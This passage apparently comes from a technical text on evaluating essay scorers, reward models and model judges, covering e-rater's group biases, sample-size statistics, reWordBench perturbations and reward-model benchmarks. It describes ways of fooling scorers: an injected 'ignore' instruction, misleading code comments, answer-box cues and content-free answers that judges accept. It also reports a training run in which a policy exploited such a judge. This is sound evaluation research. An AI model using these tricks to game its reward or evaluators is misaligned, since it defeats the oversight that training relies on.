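A later study used essays from 2009 and 2010, with 1,000 responses to each of 101 issue prompts. In this selection of its results, a positive difference means that e-rater scored higher. (The compendium labels the column as human minus e-rater, but the averages show that the subtraction went the other way.)

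| Group | Issue essays | Human average | e-rater average | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
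| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |

Essays from China made up about 4% of the sample, so their difference of 0.45 points on the six-point scale moved the overall average by less than 0.02 points. If ETS had used a broader segment that pooled the five Asian countries in the table, the difference would have been about 0.17 points.

The comparison with Taiwan also helped narrow the cause. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, reported that the discrepancy did not appear in Taiwan, whose candidates share a language with those from mainland China, so a purely linguistic explanation is unlikely. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China were teaching students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text, which human markers penalised as off-topic and e-rater did not. The discrepancy was smaller on argument essays,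 where generic passages are harder to use. This is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

Further analysis in the compendium suggested that e-rater was too lenient about language errors, overvalued long essays and occasionally undervalued content. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that markers seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. They considered whether the discrepancies reflected weaknesses in e-rater, human scoring or both.

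ETS responded by using e-rater as a check on human scores. It had considered letting e-rater replace one of the two human markers, which would have made the machine's score part of the candidate's result. Under the method it chose, one person marks the essay, and if e-rater's score is within half a point, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person marks the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human score, so the method still saved a lot of marking. Wendler and Bridgeman report that it produced no group differences of concern. ETS also developed software to detect passages that closely match other candidates' essays.

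The bias can still affect scores despite this check. Suppose a memorised essay deserves a 3 and e-rater gives it a 4. A marker who correctly gives it a 3 triggers a second reading, but a lenient marker who gives it a 4 does not, so the 4 stands. This effect should be much smaller than if the machine's score counted directly.

E-rater had more influence on the TOEFL, ETS's English-language test. TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation site, quotes an ETS description of a system that averaged the human and e-rater scores unless they differed by at least 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 5. A one-point error by e-rater would therefore move the result by half a point without prompting another reading. According to the site, ETS research found a difference of 0.25 standard deviations in favour of Chinese candidates on the TOEFL.

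Newer scorers can have different biases. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described an unpublished 2024 study in which Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o mark 13,121 essays by American school students. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 from human markers. It marked Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than humans did, and white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower. The GRE studies compared different groups, but e-rater erred in the opposite direction there, scoring essays from China too high. An organisation that replaces its scorer therefore needs to repeat the group comparisons.

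The extra shortfall may have more to do with score range than with ethnicity. Human markers gave 732 essays the top mark of 6, and GPT-4o gave it to three. Asian American students had the highest human scores, so a scorer that almost never awards a 6 would mark them down the most even if it treated equally good essays alike. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator could compare essays from different groups that received the same human score, although random errors in the human scores would complicate the result.

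### How many items a segment needs

The precise-instruction domain of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts, and a score of 42% on so few is uncertain. For an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ = 0.42 and $n$ = 160, this is 7.6 percentage points, so INF-ORM's long-run accuracy on such prompts could plausibly be from 34% to 50%. The gap of more than 50 points between its accuracy on these prompts and the safety score is far too large to be chance. A rise from 42% to 47% in its next version, however, would be very weak evidence of improvement.

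Even segments with hundreds of pairs can be too small for the comparison an evaluator wants to make. On the pairs built by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.4% on 767 arts pairs and 75.9% on 989 lifestyle pairs. The difference is 3.5 points with a margin of error of about 4.1 points, so these results do not establish that the model is worse on the arts.

To detect a change between two separate samples, an evaluator has to allow for random error in both. The number of items needed in each sample is approximately

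$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 items per sample, more than twice the size of the largest domain in RewardBench 2. Detecting a fall to 70% takes only about 290, and a fall to 78% takes about 6,500. With 160 items per sample, the evaluator could reliably detect only a fall from 80% to about 66% or lower.

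Drawing test items at random makes the problem worse for rare segments. If the help desk draws 1,000 pairs before the new version and another 1,000 after it, each sample will contain about 100 Spanish pairs, which gives only about a one in three chance of detecting the fall from 80% to 71%. The segment needs about 350 pairs in each sample, which would take a random draw of 3,500. The help desk would need fewer pairs overall if it selected Spanish pairs deliberately and gave them their true share of the weight when calculating the total.

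When only the scorer has changed, the evaluator can save far more by running the old and new versions on the same items. Items that both versions get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which version is better. Let $b$ be the share that only the old version gets right and $c$ the share that only the new version gets right. The fall in accuracy is $b - c$, and the number of items needed is approximately

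$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[b + c - (b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 75% because $b$ is 8% and $c$ is 3%, the evaluator needs about 340 items. Each item needs only one label, so that is 340 labels, compared with 2,180 for two separate samples. The more often the versions agree, the fewer labels the evaluator needs. With $b$ at 12.5% and $c$ at 7.5%, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the evaluator needs about 620 items. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the evaluator would need 1,090, which is still half as many labels as two separate samples need.

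Reusing test items saves no work for a policy's new outputs or this month's questions, which require new items. A small segment also becomes unreliable after fewer uses than a large one, because chance affects each result more.

### Many segments, many false alarms

Each additional segment is another opportunity for chance to look like a fault. Suppose a team tests 20 independent segments for a change, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and nothing has changed in any of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is

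$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

The team would therefore have a false alarm to investigate after almost two-thirds of its releases. The figure is usually somewhat lower when segments share items, because they are then not independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 segments, each test uses a threshold of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5% even if the segments overlap. The stricter threshold requires more data. To keep 80% power to detect a fall from 80% to 75%, the number of items per sample rises from 1,090 to about 2,080. In the example with the same items and 11% disagreement, it rises from 340 to about 640.

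The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which suits a team that can investigate several segments and accept an occasional false alarm. The team orders the results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if nothing had changed. It then finds the last result whose p-value is no more than its position in the order multiplied by 5% and divided by 20, and flags that segment and every one before it. The limit is 0.25% for the first result and 1% for the fourth.

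A team can also retest flagged segments on fresh items. A segment with no real change has a 5% chance of an alarm on each test, but only a 0.25% chance of an alarm on both. Only the flagged segments need new labels. However, if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real fault, the chance that both detect it is only 64%. The first test should therefore be larger when missing a fault would be serious.

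In very large segments, a difference can be statistically clear but too small to matter. The 56,058 essays by white candidates had a difference of −0.04 standard deviations. If e-rater and human scores correlate at 0.75 within the group, the margin of error is only about 0.006. The difference is almost certainly real, but ETS had good reason not to act on it because it was well inside the 0.10 limit. For the 303 essays from Japan, the same calculation gives a margin of about 0.08 around a difference of −0.02. ETS did not flag that segment, but it was barely large enough to rule out a difference that ETS would have flagged. Reporting the margin beside each difference lets readers tell these cases apart.

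Combining segments soon requires too many labels. Five subjects, four languages and three sources of output make 60 combinations, and 1,090 items in each would require 65,400 labels for every sample. The help desk would do better to choose a few segments before seeing any results, based on where a failure would do most harm, and make those large enough to detect the smallest fall it would act on. It can still explore the other combinations for clues. But a drop found by searching all 60, such as lower accuracy on Spanish router questions, needs confirming on new items, because about three combinations would show an apparent change by chance alone.

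## Test items altered in a known way

Large segments are expensive because somebody has to label every item. An evaluator can create more test items from labelled cases by altering them in ways that determine the correct verdict, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their edited summaries.

### Robustness and sensitivity

Suppose the help-desk staff preferred a two-sentence reply with the right link to a padded reply with the same link. The evaluator can test the scorer's robustness by inserting a stray space before every full stop in both replies. The short reply is still better, so the scorer should still give it the higher score. To test sensitivity, the evaluator can instead change the link in the short reply so that it leads to the invoices page. The padded reply is then better, so the scorer should give it the higher score.

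A scorer can pass either test and fail the other. A scorer that measures only length will keep the same verdict despite a few spaces or a broken link. One that responds to every difference in wording may detect the broken link but also reverse its verdict because of the spaces.

Both tests compare rankings. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, explain that few alterations leave quality exactly as it was. Quotation marks around an answer keep its meaning but make it look odd, so a slightly lower score would be reasonable. If both answers in a pair receive the marks, both lose about the same amount and their order should hold. With tildes for the altered question and answers, the requirement is

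$$r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l) \iff r(\tilde x,\tilde y_w) > r(\tilde x,\tilde y_l)$$

If the marks lower both scores by 0.4, from 2.3 and 1.7 to 1.9 and 1.3, best-of-n still picks the same reply, so a test that flagged the change would be flagging a harmless shift. However, Wu and colleagues found alterations that barely affected accuracy but changed the scores a lot, which a test of rankings alone would miss. They warn that such changes could make reinforcement learning unstable.

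### Twenty-eight alterations of one test set

Wu and colleagues applied 28 alterations to items from the first RewardBench. They tested ten of the benchmark's highest-ranked scorers, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were reward models that output a number, and three were language models that choose between two answers.

Nine of the alterations use fixed templates, for example adding quotation marks or encoding the question in a simple cipher. Ten imitate noise that might occur in use, including paraphrases, typing errors, and text converted to speech and back. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. Each alteration applies only to suitable items, and the test measures the fall in pairwise accuracy on those items.

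| Alteration | Median fall (points) | Range across ten scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around question and answers | 0 | −4 to 2 |
| One word deleted from each text | 2 | −1 to 4 |
| Typing errors using neighbouring keys | 5 | −6 to 17 |
| Preferred answer placed before the question, with an instruction to ignore it | 13.5 | 3 to 43 |
| Question encoded by shifting letters 13 places | 20.5 | 5 to 64 |
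| Same disparaging comment on every line of both programs | 3 | −22 to 20 |
| Disparaging comments on the right program, flattering ones on the wrong program | 60 | 35 to 86 |
| Each program followed by the other's code, which never runs | 48.5 | 17 to 78 |

A negative fall means that accuracy rose. Disparaging comments on both programs had little effect on most scorers, so the comments did not stop them from judging the code. But when the comments favoured the wrong program, eight of the ten scorers chose the right one less than half the time, even though comments don't change what a program does.

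A rise in accuracy after an alteration can be a sign of unstable verdicts. One reward model's accuracy rose from 70% to 91% when both programs carried disparaging comments. Verdicts can also be unstable when accuracy barely changes. If an alteration turns ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts right, accuracy stays the same, so an evaluator should count the reversals in each direction as well as measure the change in accuracy.

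The most accurate of the seven reward models on the unaltered items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

### A cue in the mathematics items

The most instructive alteration changes how RewardBench's mathematics items present their final answers. In every original item, the correct solution puts its result in a box, using a typesetting command, and the wrong solution puts its result under a heading. A scorer could therefore get 100% by always choosing the boxed answer, without assessing the mathematics.

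Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or results. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series fell from above 95% to 73%. The other scorers fell by 2 to 19 points, except one that did not fall. The swap lowered the scores of correct solutions and raised those of wrong ones, as a preference for the box would.

Suppose the format alone decides a share $p$ of the verdicts, and the scorer judges the rest on content with accuracy $a$. Its accuracy is then $p + (1-p)a$ on the original items and $(1-p)a$ after the exchange, so the fall equals $p$. On these assumptions, format decided a little over a fifth of the Skywork model's verdicts. The original figure overstates how accurately the scorer judges content, because the format always points to the right answer, and the altered figure understates it, because the format always points to the wrong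 one. Giving both solutions the same format would be a fairer test of how well the scorer judges mathematics.

The cue would have been hard to find by segmenting the test set, because every mathematics item contained it. Held-out items from the same source would have contained it too.

### Training for consistency

Wu and colleagues then tried to make a reward model more robust. They started with a collection of answers and their quality scores, and had a language model paraphrase each answer. If $s$ is the quality score and $\tilde y$ the paraphrase, the regularised reward model minimises the average of

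$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term keeps the score accurate, and the second keeps the two versions' scores close together. The second term's weight, α, was 10. If the quality score is 3.0 and the model gives the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.6, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 3.6, so training mostly closes the gap between the versions. Without the first term, the model could reduce the second to zero by giving every answer the same score.

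| Category | Standard, unaltered | Standard, altered | Regularised, unaltered | Regularised, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Regularisation roughly halved the fall in accuracy on chat items, from 15.3 points to 7.9. Of that 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points came from higher accuracy on altered items and 3.1 from lower accuracy on unaltered ones. On safety items, the fall narrowed from 9.2 points to 5.8 even though the regularised model was less accurate on both altered and unaltered items. The size of the fall is therefore a poor target on its own, and an evaluator should report both accuracies.

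Scores on unaltered items fell by between 1.7 and 5.7 points. Some of this drop may not be a real loss, since a model that stops relying on cues such as the answer box also loses the points it gained from them. Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. A language-model judge preferred the regularised model's choice in up to 59% of comparisons, which suggests that robustness helped in practice. But the same model had written the training paraphrases, so a human comparison would be more convincing.

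### Crossing correctness with style

A help desk that wants to know whether its scorer overvalues length needs pairs of answers in which length and correctness vary separately. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides such pairs for chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most items, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, because a scorer might otherwise succeed just by recognising the style of a stronger model. In chat, the wrong answer was the right one with a factual error inserted.

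Each answer has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. "Normal" accuracy covers the three in which the styles match. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer does.

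The method would quickly reveal the length bias in the help-desk scorer, which adds half a point per hundred words. Suppose the right answers have a quality of 2.0 and the wrong ones 1.2, and each comes in versions of 60, 160 and 300 words. If random errors in the score difference are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, the scorer's accuracy would be as follows.

| Right answer | Wrong answer, 60 words | Wrong answer, 160 words | Wrong answer, 300 words |
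|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 84% | 65% | 31% |
| 160 words | 95% | 84% | 55% |
| 300 words | 99% | 97% | 84% |

Easy accuracy is 97%, normal accuracy 84% and hard accuracy 50%. The overall average of 77% would look acceptable, but a scorer with no length bias would get 84% in every cell. Customers sometimes want a longer reply, but that objection doesn't apply here because the longer reply contains an error and should score lower.

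Real reward models showed the same pattern. The model with the best average in 2024, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its accuracy on the hard comparisons was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. A model that could not detect the errors would be right about half the time, so accuracy this far below 50% means that the model was scoring wrong answers higher because of their style.

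Two other models had almost identical averages, 64.9% and 64.8%, but opposite biases. The first scored 90.7% on easy comparisons and 34.5% on hard ones. The second scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it favoured plainer answers. Policies trained against them would probably drift in different directions.

One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment, and 4.47 to the same sentence with one wrong technical term. Adding a clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, so the error lowered the score by only 0.01 while the extra length raised it by 0.19.

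The grid covers only the styles its makers thought of. Liu, Yao and colleagues found one reward model that strongly preferred code with no explanation, but their three styles do not measure this bias.

### Answers with no content

A control item is a test item whose correct verdict nobody could dispute. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested language-model judges on trivia questions with reference answers. The controls included a reference answer copied word for word, which a judge should always accept, and one-word replies that didn't answer the question. Llama-2 70B accepted many of the one-word replies, although it agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers. Several judges sometimes rejected the copied reference answer.

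Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the problem on a larger scale by submitting ten content-free answers, such as lone punctuation marks and phrases that only announce a solution, to judges on five sets of questions. The judges could see the correct reference answer each time. The table compares how often the judges accepted these answers with how well they agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers. Agreement is given as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

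| Judge | Agreement with people | Average acceptance of empty answers | Highest acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted empty answers more than four times as often. The agreement test could not detect this because its answers were genuine attempts by another model. The last column gives the highest acceptance rate for any single empty answer on any question set. This rate matters more than the average when a policy is training against the judge, because the policy needs to find only one empty answer that the judge accepts. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, rejected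 most empty answers but accepted one of them 87% of the time on a set of competition problems.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. A team can measure its own judge with little effort, since nobody has to label an empty answer. If a judge rejects one such answer in all 299 independent trials, its acceptance rate for that answer is very probably below 1%, by the same calculation as for audits. The team should run separate trials for each kind of empty answer and each subject.

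Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues combined written reasoning with a majority vote of five verdicts, average acceptance fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better in mathematics, cutting the larger model's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on one set of school problems. On general reasoning questions, where judges often need to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

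These results fit Thakur and colleagues' suggestion that a judge given an irrelevant reply may assess the reference answer instead. Without the question, the judge has less basis for finding the reference correct. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

### When the altered item is at fault

An alteration can change the correct verdict by accident. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the answer to a request for two sea animals is "Dolphin and shark." After conversion to speech and back, it reads "Dolphin in Shark." The altered answer is worse, so a lower score is correct. For some alterations, including this one, Wu and colleagues required the new text to be at least 0.7 similar to the old on an automatic measure, but a sentence can easily pass such a check after losing the word "not".

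The paraphrases may also differ in meaning from the originals, since they received only some small manual checks. If paraphrasing changed which answer was better in 4% of pairs, a perfect scorer would appear to lose 4 points. Most of the ten scorers lost between 8 and 16 points on the paraphrases, so a 4% error rate would explain only part of the drop. Having people judge a sample of the altered pairs would show how much of the drop comes from changes in meaning.

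A second objection is that help desk users don't write their questions in cipher. This is a good reason to give such items little weight when the scorer monitors ordinary traffic. They matter more when the scorer is used to train a policy, because the policy will produce rare outputs if they score well. Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty answers when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept passing them.

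It therefore helps to separate changes to questions from changes to answers. A policy cannot put its user's question into cipher, but it can write flattering comments in its code or put a wrong result in a box, so changes to answers deserve attention even if no current output looks like them.

### Training on the alterations

Once a set of alterations is public, developers can train on it, and some of this training is desirable. Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM 7B on 160,000 ordinary items and 20,000 new ones, which they made from the opening sentences of worked solutions and labelled as wrong. They checked that none of the test answers appeared among the new items, and agreement with people hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary items. Training on those alone reduced average acceptance from 12.6% for the base model to 1.1% for Multi-sub RM, and adding the new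 items reduced it to 0.1%.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained on both kinds of alteration. For sensitivity, a language model rewrote answers to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. For robustness, they distrusted paraphrases, which can change the content that matters. They placed two answers under an unrelated question instead, where both are equally useless, and trained the reward model to score them as a tie. With Δ for the difference between the scores, the loss on a tie is

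$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

Srivastava and colleagues' best model outperformed the alternatives on 21 of the 23 *reWordBench* alterations they tested, without training on any of them. Its accuracy fell by a relative 19.8% from unaltered to altered items, against 21.5% for a rival method, so much of its advantage came from higher accuracy overall rather than from greater resistance to the alterations. Wu and colleagues had not yet released their items, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt them from the published description and correspondence. A developer could do the same to train a model on the alterations.

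The evaluator therefore needs to hold out kinds of alteration as well as items. Wu and colleagues trained their regularised model only on paraphrases, yet on chat items altered in other ways it fell by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 15.9 for the standard model. This smaller fall is much better evidence of general robustness than the model's improvement on paraphrases. If the help desk trains its scorer to reject replies padded with security advice, it should test the new version on replies padded with something else, such as apologies or a repeat of the customer's question.

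## Whether held-out accuracy predicts what optimisation will do

The help desk has two versions of its scorer. One ranks 72% of held-out pairs correctly and the other 76%, so the company trains its drafting model against the second, expecting better replies and less over-optimisation. Developers make the same inference when they pick a reward model from the top of a leaderboard. They assume that a scorer that ranks ordinary pairs well will also rank optimised outputs well, and that all ranking errors do about the same harm. They also assume that a good scorer is good for every policy and training method.

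In one special case the inference is exactly right. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, as in regressional Goodhart, and let $s$ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from quality. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, calculate the relation between $s$ and pairwise accuracy numerically, but it also has a short formula:

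$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a share of 0.35, and 80% to 0.65. That share is also the part of any gain in proxy score that is expected to be real, so the more accurate scorer is the better target. (Accuracy here means agreement with true quality. Accuracy against the labels of people who disagree with one another would be lower.)

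A preference for length is not independent noise, so the formula does not cover the help-desk scorer. Only experiments can establish how well accuracy predicts the outcome for scorers whose errors are not independent noise.

### Ten scorers, each in turn the gold model

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how often the proxy and the gold model preferred the same answer on RewardBench items. They also optimised one policy against each reward model, by best-of-1,280 sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty.

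To compare outcomes across gold models with different scales, they defined the normalised drop ratio. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised in the same way against the gold model. With $J$ for the average gold score,

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Despite its name, a higher ratio is better. If the gold score starts at 1.0, and optimising against the gold model raises it to 1.8 while optimising against the proxy raises it to 1.4, the ratio is 0.5. If optimising against the proxy instead lowers the gold score to 0.8, the ratio is −0.25. Adding a constant to the gold scores or doubling them does not change the ratio. The ratio becomes unstable when the gold-trained policy has barely improved, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also describes a single point in optimisation,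 so a policy with a ratio of 0.5 could still be improving or could have passed its peak.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A second statistic, Kendall's tau, implies that when two pairings were compared, the one with higher accuracy also had the better outcome about 83% of the time for best-of-n and 73% for PPO. Accuracy was therefore useful but far from decisive, and Wen and colleagues found that scorers of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

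Even these figures are uncertain. The 90 pairings reuse the same ten scorers, so they contain much less information than 90 independent experiments would. An appendix to the paper reports a correlation of 0.48 for PPO without a KL penalty, nominally the same setting that gave 0.61, and does not explain the difference. In the appendix runs, a KL penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.67, perhaps because it stabilised training, but the most accurate proxy produced the best policy less often with the penalty than without it.

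Random label flips also create an easy test, because they make some scorers plainly worse than others without giving them a shared bias. Wen and colleagues also trained scorers on different amounts of the data, with no flipped labels. Accuracy predicted best-of-n outcomes much less well for these scorers than for scorers of different sizes trained on the same data. The researchers suspect that the scorers trained on different amounts of data were too similar for accuracy to separate them.

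How far the gold score fell under heavy best-of-n selection also depended on the gold model. The score hardly fell when the gold model was the scorer trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was a scorer trained with 15% of labels flipped. This included proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent noise cannot produce such a fall, so the proxies must have had some other kind of error that accuracy did not reflect.

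### Which pairs are informative

A help desk has some choice over which answer pairs it holds out, and Wen and colleagues tested several options. They ranked many answers to each prompt by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted outcomes best when the preferred answer came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted outcomes best when the preferred answer came from the top and the rejected one from the middle.

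Their explanation is that PPO changes the policy more aggressively than best-of-n, which can only return drafts that the starting policy already writes. After PPO training, most of the policy's outputs rank high by the starting policy's standards, so the scorer has to distinguish excellent answers from good ones. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. If it is right, the company should match its held-out pairs to the quality of text it expects the optimised policy to produce.

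With best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the test and outcome covered the same subject, but this did not hold reliably with PPO. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy on one RewardBench segment and the policy's outcome in the segment named on the left.

| Outcome measured on | Best-of-n, accuracy in the same segment | Best-of-n, best other segment | PPO, accuracy in the same segment | PPO, best other segment |
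|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Harder chat | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The contrast is clearest in maths, where a scorer's accuracy on maths questions was by far the best predictor of best-of-n results on them, but the worst of the five predictors of PPO results. Best-of-n chooses an answer to each question separately, so a scorer's mistakes about chat cannot affect which maths answer is chosen. PPO adjusts one set of parameters on all the prompts together, and Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one subject changes the policy's behaviour on others. A team that trains with PPO therefore cannot assume that a scorer's high accuracy on one segment will lead to good results on that segment.

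More answers per prompt made accuracy slightly more predictive. Using five answers instead of two gives ten pairs instead of one, and raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between resampled test sets, about 0.04. Extra answers also require more labelling. Sorting five answers two at a time takes around seven comparisons, so 700 comparisons cover 700 prompts with two answers each or about 100 prompts with five. When the number of comparisons was fixed, extra answers still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

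Wen and colleagues also tried calibration error, which measures whether the margin between two scores matches the real chance that the higher-scoring answer is better. It correlated with outcomes at only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The weak correlation makes sense for best-of-n, because doubling every score changes the calibration but not which answer is chosen.

### RewardBench 2 and the policies it was meant to predict

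Malik and colleagues ran a larger study for RewardBench 2, the test set with six domains and mostly unreleased prompts. They used one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 answers to each question in seven public tests covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction-following. They then had 113 reward models each choose the best answer to each question. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

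A fairly weak policy was deliberately chosen, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of scorer made little difference. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies when a scorer has plenty of chances to choose wrongly, and a developer who selects among a strong policy's outputs should expect a lower correlation.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of their reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The table shows six of them. The two outcome columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

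| Scorer's starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

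Very poor scorers led to poor policies, as expected, but above that level accuracy made little difference. Nine scorers that suited the policy had RewardBench 2 averages from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

The three scorers built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and made the best choices among 16 answers, but they barely improved the policy when used with PPO. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Scorers that started from Tulu but learned only from the Skywork preferences, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also did worse than expected from their accuracy. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for these scorers with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

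The correlation between accuracy and outcome depends heavily on which scorers are in the sample. In the published results for the 17 scorers, accuracy and best-of-16 quality correlate at about 0.92, but this falls to about 0.66 without the three scorers trained on flipped preferences. For PPO, the correlation among the same 14 scorers is about −0.72, because the mismatched scorers combine high accuracy with poor results. A high correlation over a wide range of scorers mainly shows that a test can identify terrible ones, which does not help a developer choose between two good ones.

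For their PPO results, Malik and colleagues report each scorer's best intermediate checkpoint over several training settings. This measures the policy's peak quality but not how far quality fell afterwards, which matters for over-optimisation. Two scorers with the same peak could differ greatly in how quickly quality declines, and a team without a reliable gold score would not know when to stop training.

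*R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three public tests, including RewardBench 2. Each judge supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy in a separate run. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on general, science, code and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

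The evidence is mixed. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of reinforcement learning in simulated robot tasks. It measures accuracy as closeness to the true reward, which a simulator can supply, rather than by rankings of written answers.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's base model and prompts, instead of downloading the reward model itself. Their results support this advice for PPO, but for best-of-n the downloaded model is usually good enough.

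### Accurate scorers that teach slowly

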